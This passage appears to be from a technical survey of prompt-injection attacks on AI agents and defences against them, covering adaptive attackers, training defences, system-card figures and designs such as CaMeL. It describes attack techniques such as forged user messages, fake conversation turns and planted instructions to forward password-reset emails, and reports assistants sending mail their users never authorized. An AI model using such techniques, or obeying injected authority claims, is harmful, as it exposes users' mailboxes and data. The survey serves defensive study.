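*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, gives another example of narrow training. The group trained Qwen3-4B on a set of fixed attacks plus attacks from RL-Hammer. The RL-Hammer attacks clustered around two templates, one resembling AgentDojo's stock attack and the other a variant that mentioned the assistant's tools. After training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks, taken from InjecAgent, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

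Despite this rise, the average ASR across all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the ASR of an evolutionary search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the attack that had become more effective. The comparison is with the model before any adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether training on the RL-Hammer attacks or on the fixed ones caused the rise.

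When He and colleagues added reasoning about the user's request to the same training, the average for unseen fixed attacks fell further, to 4.2%, and the evolutionary search's ASR fell to 27.5%. Benign utility rose from 49.5% to 54.6% but remained below the original 61.9%.

Their explanation is that most defences look for signs of an injection in the outside text, which the attacker controls. An attacker can rewrite a command in an email as a description of what colleagues have agreed, so that it no longer reads like a command. The user's request stays the same however the attacker words the email. If the user asked for a summary, forwarding a message is suspicious whatever reason the attacker puts in the email.

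He and colleagues also measured how much testing with fixed attacks can overstate a defence's protection. For each of several existing defences, they recorded the highest ASR of any fixed attack and of any adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, these maximums averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The first figure comes from 420 cases and the second from 40 vulnerable ones, so part of the gap probably reflects the choice of cases. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign were among the defences that did best against fixed attacks, but they had adaptive ASRs of up to 50%.

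### Matching the model's internal state

Another approach is to train the model so that an injection changes its internal activations as little as possible. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) starts with pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains an injection. For the email assistant, both prompts could contain the same request and mailbox, with the stranger's added sentence in only one of them.

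The method compares the model's activations at the last few tokens before its reply. These are usually about six control tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and they are identical in both prompts. If *h* stands for the activations of the model in training and *h*₀ for those of the original model, then training reduces

*L* = sum over layers ℓ and shared tokens *t* of ‖*h*(injected)[ℓ, *t*] − *h*₀(clean)[ℓ, *t*]‖²

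When *L* is small, the model begins its reply in nearly the same state as if the injection were absent. The developer doesn't have to supply a correct answer, which is convenient for models that reason at length before answering, because other training methods require the model to imitate all of that reasoning.

Shah and colleagues compared this with training the model to reproduce the reply it had given to the clean prompt. They used 500 injections of two simple kinds. One kind only adds a command, and the other fakes a completed answer before adding one. To test each defended model, they trained a separate small model to attack it. The attacking model wrote eight attacks per example, and they counted an example as broken if any of the eight worked.

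The two methods ranked differently under fixed and adaptive attacks on gpt-oss-20b. In Open-Prompt-Injection, fixed attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time after activation training and 4.4% after output training. Adaptive attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time after activation training and 57.4% after output training. A developer who had run only the fixed test would have chosen output training, which did worse against adaptive attacks.

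Activation training also protected against adaptive attacks better than output training on three of the other four models. On one of these, Gemma-4-E4B-it, the difference was slight and neither method protected the model well, although both had brought the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. On the fourth model, Phi-4-reasoning, output training was more robust but made the model much worse at ordinary tasks.

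These tests involved no tools. The attacker added text to the end of a document to try to make the reply begin with a particular word. It is therefore unclear whether the method would stop an email assistant from forwarding a message after several tool calls. Such an assistant also has to use most of what it reads in an email. Shah and colleagues leave this kind of test to future work.

### Whether a found attack protects against its relatives

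When a red team finds a new attack, the developer can add its exact text to a filter, but this will stop little besides copies. Training on the attack should also help against paraphrases and other requests in the same template, if the training data includes enough of both. It is less clear whether the training helps against a different technique.

Retraining seems to help more when the training set contains many techniques. The best evidence that controls for the size of the training set comes from research on jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study which found that, with the number of training examples fixed, models resisted unseen jailbreaks better when the examples covered more strategies. They also cite evidence that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike those in the training data. Injections may behave differently from jailbreaks, but the results with RL-Hammer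 and PIPETTE are consistent with these findings.

He and colleagues tested the idea more directly on injections, but their results were less clear. They split each of two RL-Hammer runs, one with a reward for variety and one without, into five phases and trained a fresh model on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, the success rate of unseen ChatInject attacks rose from 20% against the model trained on the first phase to 25% against the model trained on the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. That is a large improvement, but it started from a much worse position, and the two runs finished only five points apart.

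Teaching the model to check the user's request can also extend protection beyond the techniques in the training data. In the experiment by He and colleagues, this reasoning made a large difference even though the added attacks were narrow. In *PIPETTE*, the attacks were more varied, and training Qwen3-4B on them without the reasoning cut ChatInject's ASR from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the reasoning lowered the ASR only to 2.4%, but raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.5% to 56.9%. Varied attacks may therefore provide much of the protection by themselves, and the reasoning may mainly help the model continue its work.

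Resisting a fixed attack it has not seen is weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker. SecAlign was trained on two simple kinds of injection and resisted stronger ones it had not seen, but its successor, Meta SecAlign, failed against the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues. The attacks that work on a retrained model may also be ones that failed on the original model, or that nobody tried. PIPETTE ran only one round of attack and training, so its training data could not cover weaknesses that the training created.

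A related attack can also come through a different channel. Anthropic's training on injections in tool results left early models more likely to obey text that a user had pasted, so protection in one channel may not carry over to another.

A developer could measure how far the protection extends by withholding one technique, such as encoding, from the training set. After training, the developer would run an adaptive search that used only encoded requests on both the original and retrained models, compare the results, and check benign utility on both. AUTOPI's attacks would suit this experiment because they are already labelled by technique, but Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a model on them.

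## What model developers report for both kinds of test

The companies that build the largest models attack them before release and publish some of the results in a system card, which describes how they tested a model and what they found. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon has a short model card and a separate safety report of over 200 pages. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as last updated on 13 October.

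### Why developers rely less on fixed sets

In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may do well against established patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. Damianakis and Psounis quote this passage and also cite Google as saying that fixed benchmarks saturate quickly. Once nearly every new model gets a nearly perfect score, the benchmark can't show which model is better.

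OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One covered connectors, which link a model to services such as email, and the other covered search and function calls. OpenAI still runs regression tests using jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

To test against new attacks, the developers rely heavily on attacking programs. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, the attacker it trained through self-play, and Google rewards its own program for finding new ways to manipulate a model. In its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic runs adaptive attackers under conditions chosen to favour them. It has also used outside red-teamers and a live bug bounty.

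### The published figures

The developers still publish results from one fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan, the company that ran the IPI Arena competition, maintains a benchmark of attacks from its competitions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report scores on it. The version in OpenAI's card has 1,810 attacks from the first months of 2026. Gray Swan estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario, then averages over the scenarios. People revised these attacks while writing them, but the benchmark replays them unchanged, so the 15 attempts are not 15 rounds of revision.

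Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 5, the July 2026 model that preceded Opus 5.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent and recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures for GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6, and Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* gives a single figure for Argon.

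The table gives every result as an attack success rate, although OpenAI and Google sometimes report the share of attacks or scenarios that the model withstood.

| Model | Attacks | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | ASR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, fixed | Combined | 1 | Unclear | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, fixed | Combined | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% | Schneier |
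| Claude Opus 5 | Unclear | Browser | Unclear | Unclear | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, fixed | Combined | 15 | Unclear | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, fixed | Tool use, coding and computer use combined | 15 | Unclear | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, fixed | Tool use, coding and computer use combined | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Combined | Average per attempt | Unclear | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
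| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Combined | Average per query | Unclear | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 0.7% | Punto Informatico |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General adaptive attacker | Tool use | 150 | Unclear | 40% | Damianakis and Psounis |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adaptive attacker limited to one technique | Tool use | Unclear | Unclear | 64% | Damianakis and Psounis |

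The safest comparisons are between models in the same test. OpenAI's two Gray Swan figures suggest that Astra is much harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results of GPT-Red's attacks suggest the same. But OpenAI says that Astra's Gray Swan result is for a version with safeguards enabled and does not say whether Sol's is too, so some of the improvement could come from the safeguards rather than the model.

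### Figures that cannot be compared

Anthropic's card reports a Gray Swan score of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's reports 27.0% for the same number of attempts. The companies may have selected different attacks or used different settings. OpenAI also notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

This makes it risky to compare Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5%. If switching from OpenAI's test to Anthropic's lowered Astra's rate by the same ratio as Sol's, Astra would score about 6.3%, still about three times Opus 5's rate. So Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better, but the size of its lead is uncertain, particularly since the safeguards may also have differed.

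The choice of attacks can even change which model appears most robust. GPT-5.6 has three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded most often on Sol, at 3.77%, compared with 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Anthropic found that Sol was the most robust of the three against Gray Swan's attacks.

GPT-Red's rate for Astra looks about 40 times lower than Gray Swan's, but much of that difference comes from the unit of counting. OpenAI averages GPT-Red's results over single queries, while Gray Swan counts a scenario as broken if any of 15 attempts succeeds. Fifteen attempts can break at most 15 times as many scenarios as one, so Gray Swan's attacks must succeed on Astra at an average rate of at least

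8.5% / 15 ≈ 0.57% per attempt

That is still nearly three times GPT-Red's 0.21%. A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the same kind, so the attacks in its training were more like GPT-Red's than Gray Swan's. To guard against this overlap for jailbreaks, OpenAI generated half of the prompts in its fixed tests with an attacker that had not supplied any training data. It describes no such split for its injection tests.

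OpenAI's card lists another relevant test under alignment. Researchers gave an agent a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access, which is an indirect injection by the definition used here. Astra never followed these instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, even though it had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

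OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to bring out this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how Sol behaves in ordinary use. The result shows that a model can resist thousands of attacks from one source and still fail about half the time in a situation that source did not cover. Astra's perfect result is harder to interpret because, if the researchers revised the test by watching Sol, they may have found Sol's weaknesses rather than Astra's.

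### What averages over settings hide

Gray Swan's single figure combines tool use, coding and computer use, and a model's resistance can differ greatly between them, as in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the security vendor SuperAlign, Anthropic recorded no successful injections in 200 attempts in constrained coding environments, even without extra safeguards. VentureBeat, however, says the same card shows that persistent attackers breached the defences more than half the time. Those breaches must have come from another setting or a different test.

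Someone building a coding agent and someone building a desktop agent would draw opposite conclusions from these results, and an average of the two wouldn't help either of them. The browser result for Opus 5 avoids this problem because it covers only one setting. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, so the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 2.3% if the scenarios are independent.

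### An attacker confined to one technique

Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model released before Argon, show how much an adaptive search can miss. The general attacker in the table broke 40% of the tool-use scenarios, while an attacker limited to turn injection broke 64%. Turn injection is a form of structural spoofing in which the attacker presumably fakes a new turn in the conversation. Damianakis and Psounis cite both figures from Google's safety report on Argon.

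The general attacker broke a smaller share of the scenarios than the confined attacker, by 24 percentage points, probably because it spent many of its attempts on techniques that worked less well. With enough attempts, it should have broken every scenario that the confined attacker broke. If the confined attacker had more than 150 attempts, that could also explain part of the gap.

The general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios and the other attacker broke 64%. An attacker who tried both approaches would break at least 64%, and could break all of them, because the two sets of broken scenarios may overlap by as little as 4% of the total. Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore resists both attackers in between 0% and 36% of scenarios, compared with 60% for the general attacker alone.

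A developer can reduce this problem by running a separate search for each technique, though this takes many more runs. Thoroughly searching just a few techniques would help, since the general attacker's successes and failures suggest which ones it tried least. Google reports that Argon does significantly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all its tests, so the 36% should not be read as a result for Argon.

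### A weakness created by training

Anthropic's training on injections in tool results created a similar gap between channels by leaving early snapshots (versions saved during development) more vulnerable to pasted instructions. The snapshots may have learned to resist instructions in tool results, but not in outside text that appears elsewhere. Pasted text arrives in the user's message, and the model should follow most instructions there.

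In the email assistant, such a snapshot might ignore an instruction in a message it fetched itself, but follow the same instruction when the user copied the message into the chat. If Anthropic had planted attacks only in tool results, its tests would have shown only improvement. The finding concerns early snapshots, so it is not evidence that the released model has this weakness. But it is a good reason to check which channels a developer tested before relying on a low rate.

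### What an outsider can check

Outsiders cannot reproduce most of these results because Gray Swan keeps most of its attack texts private, and Google does not publish the list of strategies behind its attacking program or the number of techniques the program covers. But published attacks would help real attackers, and developers could train on them, which would make the benchmark easier without necessarily making models safer.

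Outsiders also can't check whether a secret test was hard. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's 217-page safety report often gave scores that readers had no way to interpret. Google's summary says Argon resisted injections "in most test scenarios", which would be true whether it failed in 1% of them or 49%. thezvi also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, always to Argon's advantage, though the clearest example concerned flattery rather than injection.

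Another concern is that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 itself to debug its evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card. The results aren't necessarily wrong, but if the model introduced an error that made it look safer, an outsider without the test software would have little chance of finding it.

An outside company such as Gray Swan provides a partial check, because it can run the same attacks on models from several developers. Anthropic's card includes scores for competitors' models as well as its own. The most robust competitor was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Developers still decide which results to publish, and the two different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show that using the same company's benchmark doesn't guarantee the same test.

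Outside researchers can also attack developers' models. Damianakis and Psounis tested Claude Haiku 5.5 through Anthropic's public interface. Their program, AUTOPI, succeeded in six of 97 AgentDojo cases, and none of three rival programs did better. This independently supports the claim that Anthropic's models are hard to hijack, although Haiku is smaller than Opus. They recorded the version and date of each model because a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time. They also release every attack their program generated so other researchers can rescore the results.

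### How to read a claim of 1% success

Google's figure for Argon is 0.7%, which Punto Informatico reports as the share of cases in which the model executes hidden instructions. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model is very secure or whether a persistent attacker can usually hijack it.

If the 0.7% is a rate per attempt, 150 independent attempts on each scenario would break about 65% of the scenarios, assuming they are equally hard. If it is the share of scenarios broken after all 150 attempts, 99.3% of the scenarios withstood every attempt. A reader therefore needs to know what the developer counted and how many attempts the attacker had.

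The difference shows up in results for Claude Opus 4.5. In late 2025, a Gray Swan benchmark found that a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. In the IPI Arena competition, 0.5% of attempts on the same model succeeded, and participants broke 35% of the scenarios. A writer could accurately describe Opus 4.5 as 99.5% secure or as letting attackers through 63% of the time, depending on which result they cite.

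The attack set matters as much as the number of attempts. A 1% attack success rate on AgentDojo's stock attack would be unremarkable for a current model, since that attack succeeded only 4.1% of the time on Haiku 5.5. The same rate would be impressive against an attacker that had seen the user's task and revised its text 150 times. It would be more convincing if the developer had not trained the model against that attacker, and if separate searches for individual techniques had not succeeded much more often.

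Finally, the reader needs to know whether the developer tested the model alone or a whole product. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes safeguards around its agent. Classifiers scan emails and web pages before the agent's planner reads them, fixed rules restrict which web addresses it can open, and a separate agent asks the user to confirm high-impact actions. In such a product, an injected email could fool the model, but the safeguards could still stop it from sending anything out.

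A low rate with these safeguards on is relevant to someone who uses Google's product. It is much less relevant to a developer who builds an email assistant on the same model, because that assistant has only the safeguards the developer adds. The rate for the model alone is a better starting point for that developer, and a test of the finished assistant is better than either. Even that test would measure how often attacks succeed in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in real use, as TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's figures.

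## Why injection remains hard to defend against

Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022, yet it still works on some of the newest models. The usual explanation combines four claims. Instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. The model judges a text's authority partly by its style. Users want an assistant to follow some of the instructions in outside text. Finally, a defender has to stop every technique, because an attacker needs only one that works. Each claim is partly right, and together they explain why many security researchers now focus on limiting what a hijacked assistant can do.

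### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text, such as a name typed into a search form, into a database command, and the database runs any commands the text contains.

A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database parses the command before it uses the name, so it can only compare the name with its records, whatever the visitor typed.

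David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. A database handles commands and stored values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. A developer can put markers around an email and tell the model to treat it as data, but the model processes the markers and the instruction as more tokens.

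The assistant's task is also harder than the database's, because summarizing an email requires understanding it, while a database can look up a name without understanding it. The assistant has to understand any requests in the email too, since a colleague's request may be the most important part. The developer therefore can't keep the email's meaning from the model, except by having a different model read it.

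David C compares the language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid using a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He worries that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protection, and became rare only after years of breaches.

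### How well models separate instructions from data

Sharing a channel would matter less if models could reliably tell instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure this. They add a harmless test instruction *x* to the model's input, first among the instructions *s* and then in the data *d*, and compare the results. If *g*(*s*, *d*) is the model's distribution of possible replies, the separation score is

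sep(*g*) = average over (*s*, *d*, *x*) of *D*(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*))

Here, + joins two texts, and *D* measures how much two distributions differ. A model that ignores the boundary gives the same replies in both cases, so it scores 0.

Nobody can list every possible reply, so the practical test looks for a word that should appear only if the model carries out the test instruction. In one case, the model must judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the test instruction asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model answered the question. The practical score is the share of test instructions that a model ignores in the data, out of those it carries out when they are among the instructions. A model that answers 100 test questions when they are among the instructions, and 70 of the same questions when they are in the data,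 scores 30%.

None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested in 2024 separated instructions from data well. Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model either helped little or made the model less useful. The researchers also showed that the problem can occur without an attacker. They told an email client built on the model Phi-3 to summarize some messages, including one from a colleague who wanted a confirmation by email. The client called its mail-sending tool, although its instructions told it not to act on requests in emails.

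### Style as evidence of authority

Ye and colleagues looked for the cause in models' internal activations. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. They then trained a probe to identify the role from the activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

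In a conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the markers were correct. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. The model's internal representation of the text thus depended almost entirely on the style of the writing.

The same thing happened with text written in a user's style. On four open models, its probability of being user text was still 76% to 88% even when the markers labelled it as tool output.

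This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command, to upload a file of secrets, inside 212 different wrappers and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarize. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command looked least like user text to the probe, and 70% in the group where it looked most like it.

That result is a correlation, since the more user-like wrappers could have been more persuasive for another reason. A second experiment is better evidence of a cause. The attacker's text imitated the model's own reasoning and argued for answering a harmful request. When another model rewrote the text to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments in the imitated style succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. The quality of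 the argument therefore seems to have mattered little, although the rewriting may have changed more than style.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorizing attacks instead of recognizing who is speaking. They add that memorization makes models less useful, because a model that learns to distrust requests to upload files may also distrust such requests from the user. But they examined the activations of only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The most resistant closed models may work differently, and outsiders can't examine their activations.

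### Building the distinction into the model

A developer could try to give instructions and data different representations from the start. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which is normally the same wherever the token appears. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the list for every token in the data, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The application chooses which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by choosing different words.

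They trained small open models with this change on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of similar models that used only markers and a warning. Averaged across the models, the success rate of injections in BIPIA's text documents fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. For attacks from the StruQ research, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

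These results support the claim that the shared representation is part of the problem. A parameterised query prevents a database from running a value as a command, whereas a model with ASIDE has to learn to treat rotated text as data and sometimes still follows instructions in it. The tests used fixed attacks and single-turn conversations, so they are weak evidence of how well ASIDE would resist an adaptive attacker.

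Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some attacks possible. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that use false data instead of instructions in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The agent treats the attacker's data as trustworthy and acts on it. They found that these attacks could make web agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where the attacker wanted, and make coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, run the attacker's code. A defense therefore has to distinguish trustworthy data from untrustworthy data, as well as instructions from data.

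### When an email's request is legitimate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for autonomous assistants. Their argument has five parts:

1. A useful assistant has to let outside text influence what it does. If an email asks for a travel refund and reports that the department head has approved it, the user may want the assistant to process the refund.
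2. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context: who asked, who will receive the result, whose information it involves, what kind of action or information it is, and who authorized it. This list comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum.
3. An attacker can lie about any of these. The department head may have approved nothing. The attacker can also appeal to the user's interests, for example with a false warning that an important client is about to leave.
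4. The assistant can't check every such claim before it has to act.
5. When it can't check, it has to trust the claim or reject it. If it trusts such claims, attacks succeed, and if it rejects them, it blocks legitimate requests.

They prove a version of the last part. Let *o* be everything the assistant knows when it decides, including the results of any checks. Suppose that *o* is the same whether the approval is real or invented, and that the assistant processes the refund with probability *p*. Then

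Pr(acts when the approval is false) + Pr(refuses when it is real) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

However well its developer has trained it, an assistant will either fall for at least half of such attacks or refuse at least half of the matching legitimate requests. If it falls for only 10% of the attacks, for example, it will refuse 90% of the legitimate requests.

The proof is sound, but it depends on the real and false approvals looking identical to the assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not shown such a pair exists in every deployment. If the assistant can look up the approval in the company's expense system, verify a cryptographic signature or ask the user, the two cases no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, without proof, that attackers will find claims that the available checks don't cover, and that such claims will become more common as assistants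 work more independently.

The theorem also leaves the developer free to choose which error to accept for each kind of action. Suppose that a share *q* of the requests that look alike are attacks, that obeying an attack costs *L*, and that refusing a legitimate request costs *B*. Acting is cheaper on average when

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *L*

If 1% of the requests are attacks, the assistant should act as long as a successful attack does less than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may be true of confirming a meeting but probably isn't of paying an invoice, so the assistant should check with someone before paying.

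### How assistants handle false permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether current models can tell what a user has authorized. A user asked an email assistant to read or summarize mail, without authorizing it to send any. An attacking model wrote emails claiming that permission already existed and revised them using a judge's feedback, with up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent an email in 96.7% of the scenarios. The attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, while untailored emails from a fixed set succeeded in only 0.67%. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

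For the 96.7% figure, any use of the mail-sending tool counted as a success. The developer's instructions told the assistant to judge for itself whether sending was appropriate and to send without asking the user, and the example emails asked for routine confirmations. The test is good evidence that the assistant could not tell a forged permission from a real one, but weaker evidence that it would forward password-reset messages to a stranger.

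Training a model to resist injections did not help with this problem. When the user had asked only for a summary, the open model Llama 3.3 70B sent an email in 54.0% of cases where the message claimed false authority and in 49.8% of cases where it didn't. The rates for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, were 88.2% and 85.1%. Neither model sent anything in response to the more obvious attacks from LLMail-Inject. But when asked to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of those attacks and Meta SecAlign only 54.6%.

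Two detectors performed close to chance at picking out the emails with false claims, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59. They read only the email, which doesn't show what the user had authorized.

Some of the failures came from vague instructions and were easy to fix. In another test, a colleague's message contained two requests. The user had authorized one but not the other, which required writing to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Receiving some ordinary requests first also reduced the share of requests beyond its permission that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out, from 29.9% when it had no history with the sender to 7.0%.

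### One working technique is enough

A defence has to work against every technique an attacker might try. Suppose that it has a 99% chance of stopping each of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one technique works is

1 − 0.99³⁴ ≈ 29%

An attacker can try many injections without knowing in advance which one will succeed, but a defence has to stop them all. This imbalance helps explain why Nasr and colleagues could break twelve published defences.

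An attack may have to get past several defences. If a detector misses 20% of attacks, the model obeys 5%, and limits on its tools allow 10% of the resulting actions, only 0.1% of attacks succeed, provided the defences fail independently. In practice they may not, because an email that looks harmless to a detector may also look harmless to the model. Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, since attackers will probably have to refine their text.

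Damianakis and Psounis's tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 are the best evidence that attacks can be hard to find. AUTOPI's full sweep ran the assistant about 44,500 times and succeeded on six of the 97 sampled cases (6.2%), only two more than AgentDojo's stock attack. CtH and PIMiner each succeeded on five, and AutoDojo succeeded on four of the 57 cases it could attempt.

All the successful attacks were in the Slack, travel and banking environments. The three programs that could attack the office workspace, which includes email, broke none of its 40 cases. But CtH broke 84.1% of all cases on Qwen3.6-35B, so models differ greatly in how hard they are to hijack.

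A better attacker might succeed more often than the ones in these tests. Six successes in 97 cases are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%. The attacking programs used open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and a stronger model might write more convincing emails. Damianakis and Psounis searched for ways to phrase a given request but did not vary where the text appeared. The results show that a well-trained model can resist several capable attackers, but they do not rule out a working attack.

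### Whether "never eliminated" is a proof

Damianakis and Psounis, citing the NCSC and OpenAI, write that the research community broadly considers injection "not solvable, only containable" in practice. David C writes more cautiously in the NCSC article that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way developers mitigated SQL injection, though he states more firmly elsewhere that no product can fully remove the risk.

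These are forecasts, based partly on the fact that researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong. That record can't rule out a better defence, and the results on Haiku 5.5 show that attack success rates can fall a long way. The forecasts are also based on the argument that models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. That argument is about today's models, and ASIDE shows that developers can change how a model represents its input.

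The theorem by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proves that better training can't help an assistant that has no way to distinguish a true claim from a false one. This doesn't mean that an assistant must obey a stranger's request for password-reset emails, because the user loses nothing if the assistant refuses.

The forecast is therefore well supported if it means that some attacks will always work on assistants that act on claims they can't check, but much less so if it means that models can't become far more resistant. Either way, a developer building an email assistant today needs protection beyond the model's own resistance, because even a low attack success rate can be serious when one success exposes a whole mailbox.

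### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

A developer can use ordinary software to restrict what the model can do, on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control it. Such software allows or blocks an action by fixed rules, so more persuasive wording doesn't help the attacker.

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an email assistant loses its ability to send mail once it reads a stranger's message. The drawback is that it can no longer answer strangers without the user's help.

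CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows the assistant to do more by separating planning from reading. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send tomorrow's agenda to the address that Priya gave in her latest email. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds Priya's email, extracts an address from it, fetches the agenda and sends the agenda to that address.
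2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the email's text.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. The address carries a label showing that it came from Priya's email.
5. Before sending the agenda, the interpreter checks a policy that the developer wrote in advance. The policy might allow agendas to go only to people invited to the meeting. If the address belongs to someone else, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

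Suppose Priya's email contains a planted instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages. The reading model may try to follow it, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that fetches those messages. The attacker can't add a step by rewording the instruction, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the email. A parameterised query protects a database in a similar way.

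The attacker can still change a value. The planted text might make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Priya's, and then only the policy protects the agenda. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on how well developers write its policies.

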